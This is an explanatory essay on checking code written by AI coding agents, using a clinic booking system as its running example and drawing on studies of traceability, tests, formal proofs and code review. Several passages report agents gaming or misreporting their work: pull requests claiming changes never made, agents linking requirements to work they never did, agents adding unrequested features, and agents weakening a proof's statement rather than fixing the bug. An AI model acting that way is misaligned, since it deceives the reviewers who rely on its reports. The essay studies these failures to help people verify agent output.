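How much the standard requires of a project depends on how serious a failure would be. According to Modern Requirements, another vendor, this severity determines which objectives apply and how many the project must meet "with independence", meaning that someone other than the author checks the work. A team that lets its coding agent write the code, the tests and the links has no such independence unless it adds a separate check.

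Regulation does not guarantee good links. Rempel describes an analysis of trace data that companies submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration for medical device approval. All the submissions tried to follow the agency's guidelines, but almost all had serious deficiencies, such as missing links, redundant links and links at the wrong level of detail, which made it hard to understand why individual links existed. Links also become outdated as a system changes, and Rempel found that projects rarely plan them and often add them as an afterthought. The clinic would have no regulator checking its table, so its links would probably become outdated faster.

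### Whether links help developers

The best evidence that trace links are useful comes from a controlled experiment, *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability when evolving and maintaining a software system?* (Mäder and Egyed, 2015). In it, 71 people worked on real maintenance tasks from two existing projects, a scheduling program and a healthcare system. They had trace links for only half of the tasks. They sketched their solutions on paper so that the results would depend on how well they solved the problem, not on their programming skills. The software vendor itemis puts the total at 461 solved tasks.

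With links, people were 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. For example, a group that would have solved 40 tasks correctly without links would solve 60 with them.

These effects are large, and the clinic will face the same situation, in which people have to change code they didn't write. But the experiment measured only the benefit of existing links, not the work of creating them and keeping them accurate. It also didn't test whether links help a reviewer find defects in a new system.

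In a follow-up study, Rempel and Mäder looked directly at defects in medium to large open-source projects. Mäder (2015) summarises the study in *The benefits of traceability during software implementation*. For each component, they measured how far the existing links supported a given development activity and compared this with its number of defects. They found a statistically significant relationship, and Mäder concluded that traceability improves software quality.

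The method doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the developers of those projects chose what to link. Careful developers may keep better links and also write better code. Simple components may be easier to link and less likely to have defects. Defects could also lead to missing links, if developers rushing to repair an unreliable component don't stop to record them. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as a component's size, but carefulness is hard to measure. The follow-up therefore shows an association between links and defects, and the experiment remains the better evidence that links cause an improvement.

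### Recovering missing links with a language model

Code from agents usually arrives without trace links, so researchers have tried to recover the links afterwards with language models. They judge the results by two measures:

precision = correct links reported ÷ all links reported

recall = correct links reported ÷ all correct links that exist

In *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*, Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on three Java systems for which people had already established the correct links between requirements and code. One was eTour, a tourism system with 58 use cases (step-by-step descriptions of what a user does) and 116 code files. That makes 6,728 possible links, of which 308 are correct. When the researchers gave the model all the code and told it to prefer wrong links to missed ones, it reported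 1,141 links, including 269 correct ones. So 23.6% of the links it reported were correct (its precision), and it found 87.3% of the correct links (its recall).

| Method on eTour | Correct | Wrong | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judges only the 20 files most similar to the use case | 169 | 145 | 139 | 53.8% | 54.9% |
| Model reads all the code | 188 | 148 | 120 | 56.0% | 61.0% |
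| Model reads all the code and prefers wrong links to missed ones | 269 | 872 | 39 | 23.6% | 87.3% |
| Two agents argue for and against links, and a third decides | 257 | 540 | 51 | 32.2% | 83.4% |

eTour was the easiest of the three systems on most measures. Across all of them, the method with the highest recall averaged 80.9% recall and 17.8% precision, and the debate averaged 71.0% and 24.5%.

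Many of the missed links involved files whose wording had little in common with the requirement. In one eTour use case, a tourist leaves feedback about a site. One file the use case depends on never mentions feedback, visits, ratings or comments, and another devotes only 30 of its 281 lines to the task. Errors introduced when the code comments were translated from Italian could also mislead the model. The clinic's constraint might be just as hard to find, since it could be one line in a file that makes ten other database changes.

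Other recent studies report similar recall. *TraceLLM* (2026) achieved about 60% to 70% and concluded that people still have to check the results. *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability* (2025) found recall between 47% and 75% with high precision, possibly because documentation often mentions code by name. Some models in that study also reported links to code that was not in the files they received. GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and the models in the 2025 study are even older, so current models would probably do better.

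Banerjee and colleagues favour high recall because a person can reject a wrong link more easily than find a missing one. High recall suits a developer who wants to see everything a change might affect, but it is much less suitable for a reviewer looking for omissions. On eTour, the high-recall method reported about 20 links per use case, when only about five were correct. If the clinic's agent had forgotten R3, the model would probably still link it to several files that mention reminders, so the IT manager would no longer see an empty cell. The eTour data can't show how often this would happen, because all but one of the use cases were implemented in the code.

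### When the agent writes its own links

An agent can record each link as it writes the code, so that no one has to recover the links later. *ReqToCode* (2026) proposes embedding the links in the code so that the program will not build if one of them breaks. This would catch a link to a requirement that the team has deleted, but not a link to the wrong requirement.

*Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development* (Panda, 2026) tested a simpler version, in which the model had to cite a requirement's number on every non-trivial line. A program then looked for cited numbers that were not in the specification. Panda planted unrequested functions, libraries and optimisations in the code, all of which passed the functional tests. The program caught 86.4% of these additions in code by Claude Sonnet 4.6, across 20 tasks, and 88.0% in code by GLM-5-turbo, across 50. It raised no false alarms. It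 caught none of the additions when the code had no citations, because it had nothing to compare with the specification.

The test was easy, though, because the planted lines were supposed to cite invented requirement numbers, which the program checks for. It missed the lines that cited nothing. An agent that adds something on its own initiative seems more likely to cite a real requirement, or none. For example, the clinic's agent could label the error-reporting file with R1 on the grounds that error reports help staff notice double bookings. The label would pass because R1 is in the specification.

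An agent that misinterprets a requirement is also likely to repeat the error in its links. If it wrongly treats a lock as satisfying R1, it will link the lock to R1 and add a test that passes. It may even link R1 to work it never did. In Gong and colleagues' study of misleading pull requests, the main problem in 55% of the faulty descriptions of test changes was that they claimed changes the agent had not made. A false entry in the table's last column is especially harmful because a reviewer who sees a test listed may stop looking.

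A reviewer can check a link between code and a test by removing the code and running the test again. The IT manager could ask a colleague to delete the slot constraint from a copy of the system and send the 100 simultaneous requests. If the test still passes, it does not depend on the constraint, and the link is of little use. For links between requirements and code, a second model could list the links without seeing the agent's list, and a person could examine the rows where the two lists differ. Both models might still make the same mistake, so someone should also check the most important rows directly.

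### The Ariane 5 failure

The European rocket Ariane 5 failed on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, because of a decision whose reasons were hard to trace from the code. The rocket veered off course about 40 seconds into the flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains the failure.

Two identical units measured the rocket's movements, one active and one on standby. Their software was almost the same as on the earlier Ariane 4. Part of it aligned the unit before launch but kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. This part calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, a format that cannot hold numbers above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value became too large. The conversion caused an error, and the active unit shut down,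 as its specification required. The standby unit had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

The engineers had known that such conversions could fail. They had identified seven variables at risk but protected only four, partly because they wanted the computer to use no more than 80% of its capacity. They reasoned that the other three either had physical limits or had a large margin of safety, but they were wrong about horizontal velocity.

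The project's partners had agreed on the decision at several contractual levels, but the Board found no direct reference to the justification in the source code. Because the project had so much documentation, the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". A link from each unprotected conversion to its justification would have let a reviewer find the argument and ask how large the margin was.

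To answer that, the reviewer would also have needed the new rocket's trajectory, which the partners had agreed to leave out of the units' requirements and specification. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables. No one tested the units under simulated Ariane 5 flight conditions either, mainly because the specification didn't call for it. The engineers could have traced every requirement in that specification to a passing test and still missed the fault.

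Tracing backwards might not have helped much either. The alignment software kept running after lift-off because of a requirement from more than ten years earlier, which let Ariane 4 resume its countdown quickly after a late hold. Engineers had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the project kept the software the same for both rockets. The code traced to a requirement, so it was not an orphan in the usual sense, and someone would have had to ask whether that requirement still applied.

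The Board called the review process "a contributory factor in the failure". Reviewers had not fully analysed the software's limitations or realised that the tests would not expose them. The Board acknowledged that the programme's reviews had dealt with thousands of other problems, and that design errors of this kind are not easy to detect. It also praised the project's documents for their completeness and traceability.

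ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* lists 14 changes, several of which concern the reasons behind the code. Recommendation 12 is to give justification documents "the same attention as code" and to find better ways of keeping the two consistent. Recommendation 5 includes identifying every implicit assumption in the code and its justification documents about values from the equipment, and checking these assumptions against the limits on the equipment's use. Recommendation 9 is to include reviewers from outside the project who consider "the substance of arguments" instead of confirming that checks were done.

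These recommendations support reviewing design rationale, but not as a replacement for reading code. Recommendation 9 covers specifications, code and justification documents together. In this case, the unprotected conversion was in the same place in the code as protected conversions of similar variables, a useful clue that a reviewer who read only the specification would have missed.

### Complete links to a wrong assumption

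The clinic could have made the same mistake with its original design. R1 would link to D1, D1 to the lock in the application's code, and the lock to a test that passes on a single server. Every cell in the row would be full and every link correct, but the design would still be wrong.

Adding assumptions to the table makes this kind of fault easier to find. In the original design, A1 would have had its own entry, linked to D1, with the configuration file as evidence and a field for the name of the person who confirmed it. A blank field would have shown that nobody had. Later, anyone planning to add a server could look up A1 and see which decisions depended on it.

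## What design approval leaves unchecked

The booking system could have serious faults that none of the approved documents mention, even if the clinic's IT manager has confirmed every assumption in the table and her script shows that the slot constraint is in the live database.

### Faults that appear in no design document

Some of these faults are ordinary coding errors. For example, when a patient cancels one weekly physiotherapy visit, a small mistake in the code could cancel the whole course, and the program would keep running normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs, where software breaks the unwritten rules of how it should work. They rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

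Insecure details are just as hard to see in a plan. "Reception can search for patients by name" describes both a safe search and an unsafe one. The unsafe one pastes whatever someone types straight into a database command, so an attacker could type a command instead of a name and read the whole patient list.

A design may also lack detail about behaviour under load. The page that lists appointments might query the database separately for each one. At five milliseconds per query, ten test appointments would load in a twentieth of a second, but 2,000 real ones would take ten seconds.

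Finally, the agent may add features that aren't in the approved design. It might include a page that exports all bookings as a spreadsheet, because many booking systems have one. Nobody approved the page, so nobody has decided who may open it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which one student's agent styled the board of a simple game although the task didn't ask for it. That addition was harmless, but an unapproved export page could let the wrong people see a list of patients.

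### What tests can replace

Developers who have stopped reading code mostly rely on tests. In *I No Longer Read My Agents' Code*, Bouchery (2026) describes a workflow in which a person first approves the specification. The agent then derives acceptance tests from it in ordinary language, with as many unusual cases as it can find, before writing any code. It also turns the tests into a script that queries the application without a language model, so that a model can't invent a pass. Bouchery concedes that the results are only as good as the tests.

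Writing the tests before the code prevents errors in the code from influencing the tests. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites research in which incorrect code in the prompt made models' tests less accurate and less likely to catch bugs. An agent that has just read the faulty cancellation code may write a test that expects the whole course to disappear. But if the agent misread the specification, its tests and code will share the mistake, whichever it writes first. Tests in ordinary language help catch such mistakes, because a receptionist can understand "Ana cancels the third of six visits, and the other five remain" and notice if that case is missing.

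Some requirements can't be reduced to a test. In *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, nikomatsakis (2026) gives the example of a warning that every relevant form must display prominently. He suggests letting an agent judge such requirements, but making it save an evidence file with its reasons and the code and tests it relied on. An automatic check blocks the change if this file is missing or if the code it lists has since changed. Other agents can review the reasons later and may notice something the first one overlooked. The check doesn't assess the quality of the reasons, so a complete set of evidence files shows only that an agent wrote something about each requirement.

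### A healthcare platform whose operator did not read the code

Ferris and Bonilla studied a system that a healthcare practice used for note-taking, scheduling and payroll. Its operator, who built and ran it largely in this way, had no formal training in software engineering and could not have built it alone. The researchers interviewed her in June and August 2026 and, where they could, compared her account with six months of project records, including decision logs and incident reports.

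At the start of each session, the main coding agent read a rulebook and the current task lists because it no longer had the earlier conversations. The operator described the feature she wanted and approved or revised the agent's proposed approach. The agent then wrote the code, which had to pass the project's tests. A separate agent that had not seen the conversation reviewed the change. The operator tried the result on a private copy of the system, and nothing went live without her approval.

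Fresh agents could also audit wider parts of the system, and for difficult decisions she could put the same question to models from several companies, none of which saw the others' answers. She also decided which lessons went into the rulebook. The coding agents had no access to live data, so their mistakes could not directly damage patients' records.

When the operator confirmed a bug, an agent fixed it, looked for similar ones and, where appropriate, added a test. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. So the project recreated specific failures to see whether the tests caught them.

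Ferris and Bonilla compared the checks that had built up over time with outside security guidance: two lists of common web risks, a list of dangerous software weaknesses and the security rule in US health-privacy law. The checks covered 69 of the 84 items (82%), although nobody had consulted these documents while creating the checks. That is a good result for someone without training, but the guidance is public and the models had probably seen much of it. The 82% also measures only what the checks addressed, not whether the platform was secure.

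Several checks were misleading. Backup monitors confirmed that intermediate steps had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had produced a result. If five of 50 checks failed to run and the other 45 passed, the report would show a 100% pass rate.

In the most serious incident, a monitor misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations. The safeguard caused the damage because it could attempt repairs without anyone's approval.

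The clearest failures were in things the operator couldn't see. She could open a page on the private copy and judge whether it worked, but she had to rely on other software for reports on backups and audits. Approving a design that included nightly backups wouldn't have helped. At the clinic, a better check would be to restore last night's backup on a spare machine and look up a few of yesterday's appointments.

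From these incidents, Ferris and Bonilla drew four concerns that would apply to most automated checks. A check should test for the intended outcome, leave evidence that it ran, show when results are missing, and have too little authority to do harm when it is wrong.

The study covers one operator and one platform, with no comparison system. It does not show that the workflow reduced defects or that the platform was secure or complied with the law. The operator also helped create the rules that the study examined, which may have made the account too favourable. The records can include only the failures that somebody noticed. The agents that reviewed code came from the same family of models as the agent that wrote it, so they may all have missed the same problems.

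### Proving a property for every input

Testing can miss faults in cases nobody tried. Clark Barrett, who co-founded a company that sells verification tools, says in Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* that with testing "you're never quite sure" you have found every problem. Formal verification can rule out a particular kind of fault completely. Someone states a property of the program in exact mathematical language, an agent writes a proof that the program has it, and a small program called a proof checker confirms every step.

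Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. A person would review the property to be proved but wouldn't need to read the proof, because a checker rejects any invalid proof and the agent has to try again. For the clinic, the property might be that no sequence of requests ever leaves two active bookings in one slot. The test with 100 simultaneous requests covers one sequence, while a proof would cover them all.

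Proofs used to be far too expensive for most software. The operating-system kernel seL4 has about 8,700 lines of code, and *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that verifying it took years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), and took a few weeks, according to *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026).

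The project started from existing "fuzz tests", which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. The team turned the expected outcome of each test into the property that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. Claude proved this for 239 entry points, the places where the tests feed data into a library. According to the Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026), Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed.

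These proofs were more trustworthy because Claude took the properties from tests that people already used instead of inventing them. The proofs were also about the compiled program that a machine runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler or Claude's interpretation of the source code.

But the guarantee is narrow. It assumes a simplified model of Linux and RISC-V processors, with a single thread and a fixed amount of memory. Most servers use x86 processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents what Leip believes is the first published proof covering a complete program of a common kind on Linux and x86. The proofs also don't cover whether a library gives the right answer. A library that reads dates could return the wrong year for every input and still never crash. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, therefore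 wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and name the properties they have proved.

### A true proof of a weak property

A property can be true and still tell a reviewer much less than it seems to. Ten agents built lean-zip, a program that compresses files, and proved it correct in Lean, a language for writing and checking proofs. kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, quotes one of its main theorems, which in simplified notation reads:

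for all data under one gigabyte, decompress(compress(data)) = data

This looks like a complete description of compression. But suppose a lazier agent had written a program in which both functions return their input unchanged:

compress(data) = data

decompress(data) = data

The theorem also holds for this program, and a proof checker would accept the proof, even though the program would never make a file smaller. lean-zip does compress files, and its agents proved more than this one theorem, but someone who approved only the theorem would have no grounds for rejecting the version that doesn't compress.

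A reviewer can look for this weakness by imagining the most useless program that would satisfy the property. At the clinic, a system that rejects every booking would satisfy R1, because no two patients would hold the same slot. The clinic therefore needs a second property, that a patient who requests a free slot gets it.

Even good properties cover only what someone thought to include. When kirancodes had Claude attack lean-zip with more than 105 million generated inputs, Claude found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found one in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proofs assumed was correct. It also crashed the archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about, using a 156-byte file that listed several exabytes of contents.

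Agents can also weaken a property themselves. Tolmach and Klaus, whose employer sells verification services, point out that an agent rewarded for finishing a proof has an incentive to change the statement instead of finding the bug. They cite a study in which an agent formalized graduate-level mathematical statements. Lean accepted 89.5% of the formal versions as well formed, but only 60.5% kept the original meaning. So formal verification replaces some code reading with a short but demanding design review, and the reviewer has to understand the formal statement or have a reliable translation.

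Proofs also take agents time, and nikomatsakis expects people to skip them when a proof would be more trouble than the mistake it could prevent. A proof would probably make more sense for the clinic's booking rule than for its opening-hours page.

### The argument for ending code review

Monperrus argues that agents should take over code review completely for most changes. The paper presents no new experiment. It considers the four goals developers usually give for review, which are finding defects, enforcing standards, passing on knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. In Monperrus's view, agents can meet each goal at lower cost, checking every change against the whole project and its history at any hour and writing explanations for whoever needs them.

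Monperrus also argues that having people review agents' code is a dead end. The code looks plausible and its errors are subtle, so people approve it when the tests pass rather than make the effort to scrutinise it. As agents write faster, more code waits for review and the reviews get worse. Developers at large organisations already spend 10% to 15% of their hours on review. Since the defects that only a person would catch are becoming rarer, Monperrus concludes that mandatory review is no longer worth the effort.

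This part of the argument fits the evidence on habituation and on unread pull requests. The case that agents are good enough is weaker. Much of it rests on agents' success at fixing reported bugs, where tests exist to confirm the fix, but a reviewer has to notice problems that nobody has reported. Monperrus also calls agents' reviews deterministic, meaning the same code always gets the same review, while nikomatsakis relies on their randomness to catch what an earlier run missed.

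The paper's conclusion is less sweeping than its title. Monperrus would still involve people in architecture decisions with lasting consequences, security-critical parts of regulated systems, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has received. A named person would also approve code where the law requires someone to be accountable. The clinic handles medical data, so some of its code would probably fall within these exceptions. Monperrus answers the objection that agents can't judge whether a change suits the architecture by saying that this judgment belongs in design documents, decision records and architecture reviews. The argument for ending code review therefore depends on design review working well.

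### Accountability and shared errors

Osmani (2026) argued for human sign-off in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, published in January, before Monperrus' paper. Osmani quotes an old IBM training maxim that a computer "can never be held accountable" and argues that a person must take responsibility however much of the code the AI wrote. Monperrus would govern approvals by agents like any other automated gate and address ethical questions when setting requirements and monitoring the live system.

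Accountability alone doesn't settle whether anyone should read the code. The operator of the healthcare platform was accountable for every release but read almost none of the code. Patients can complain to the person who signed off on a release, but the sign-off protects them only if that person had a realistic chance of finding the fault. For a login system, that probably means reading the code or getting someone qualified to do so.

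The case for having people read the code is stronger when the agents that write and review it make the same errors. Monperrus accepts that a model may miss the kinds of weakness it tends to introduce. The paper proposes requiring agreement among several independent agents (preferably running different models), allowing them to answer "unsure", and using specialised models for security.

If each of three such agents misses a certain fault one time in five and their misses are unrelated, all three will miss it in 0.8% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If training on the same public code gave them the same weakness, all three will miss it together about one time in five. jbohnslav, in *code review in the age of agents*, warns against running copies of the same generic review and suggests that each engineer write a prompt based on what they look for.

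Human reviewers also share blind spots, and they get tired. But a person who reads the export page may ask why the clinic needs it, while agents checking the code for errors may all conclude that it works.

### What people understand after using an agent

Teams also learn how a system fits together by reading one another's code. Osmani asks how an engineer can repair a failure at two in the morning if even the code's author can't explain it. Monperrus answers that an agent can generate an explanation on demand, but admits that teams may lose the informal conversations in which people pass on knowledge that nobody writes down.

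Balepur and colleagues measured what people understood about code they had produced with AI. They randomly assigned computer science students to build a small web game with one of two tools, both using GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the students' files. The other was a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so the students had to write or adapt the code themselves. The researchers excluded five students who failed attention checks, leaving 54.

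The students had 50 minutes to build the game. Then, without access to their code, they answered 12 questions about it, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a certain line changed. Finally, they had 20 minutes to add three features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. Nobody had told them about the questions or the extra features in advance.

The agent group built the game faster and more accurately but understood it much less well. One student wrote, "I didn't have to think at all." The gap in comprehension was more than 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a large effect.

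The agent group scored slightly higher on the extra features, apparently because they started from better code. When the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the first version, the chatbot group did better. This adjusted result is less certain than the others because building an accurate game with only the chatbot takes more skill, so the adjustment may compare stronger students in the chatbot group with weaker ones in the agent group. The researchers also adjusted for scores on a short web development quiz, which would remove only part of that difference in skill.

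Among students who used the agent, those who accepted its edits one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who let edits through automatically. But the students who accepted edits individually also knew more to begin with, and each group had only six or seven students. Even the higher-scoring group fell short of the chatbot group's average. So reading edits may preserve some understanding, but probably less than writing the code does.

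The experiment didn't test whether reviewing a design would help. Someone who has studied the clinic's decision records might know why the slot constraint exists but not where to find it, and a good trace table would show them. Experienced engineers working on larger systems with current agents might also get different results. But the students knew less about their code after a single session, and after a year of working this way, a team may have nobody who can judge an agent's explanation of the system. The team may also fail to notice the code becoming too tangled to modify, which is partly why Beck still reviews it.

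### Choosing which code to read

If people can read only part of the code, they should choose that part by how much harm a fault would do, how easily someone could undo the harm, and how unfamiliar the code is. The amount of harm matters most. Osmani recommends that a person examine possible attacks whenever code touches logins, payments, passwords and other secrets, or input from strangers. Reversibility matters because tests and monitoring can deal with a fault that someone can quickly repair, but a patient's medical details can't be made private again after a leak. Unfamiliar code needs more attention because the team has no past failures to learn from and its tests may miss important cases.

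| Part of the clinic's system | If it is wrong | Can someone undo it? | Is it unfamiliar? | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for who can see an appointment | A stranger sees medical details | No | No | A person reads every line |
| Merging duplicate patient records | One patient's notes end up in another's file | Only with great difficulty | Yes | A person reads every line, then tries it on a copy |
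| Slot constraint | Two patients arrive at once | Partly | No | A person reads it, since it is a few lines long |
| Reminder times | Texts arrive at night | No, but the harm is small | No | Tests, including days when the clocks change |
| Opening-hours page | Visitors see the wrong hours | Yes | No | Someone looks at the page |

This can make reading manageable. If the clinic's system has 20,000 lines and the first three rows account for 600 of them, a reviewer could read those in two sessions of 300 lines.

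Large companies have had some success at sorting changes by risk. According to DX, more than 331,000 of the changes that Meta's RADAR reviewed went into use. DX also reports that developers later reversed these changes about a third as often as others, though RADAR handles only the safer ones. A small clinic couldn't easily copy Meta's sorting, which combines several kinds of automated analysis.

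Sorting changes can fail when a change looks trivial. Bouchery describes a colleague who had to change a port number, which one program uses to reach another. The team updated the specification first and discovered that only the port separated the database's write traffic from its read traffic, which nobody had written down. A rule based on the size of a change would have let this one through, and an agent reading the old specification would have had no reason to flag it.

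The agent that wrote the code shouldn't decide on its own which parts are risky. The IT manager could list the sensitive files and have software require a person's approval whenever one changes. She could also ask a colleague to read a few hundred lines chosen at random from the rest. If the colleague finds a serious fault, the clinic should add that kind of code to the list.
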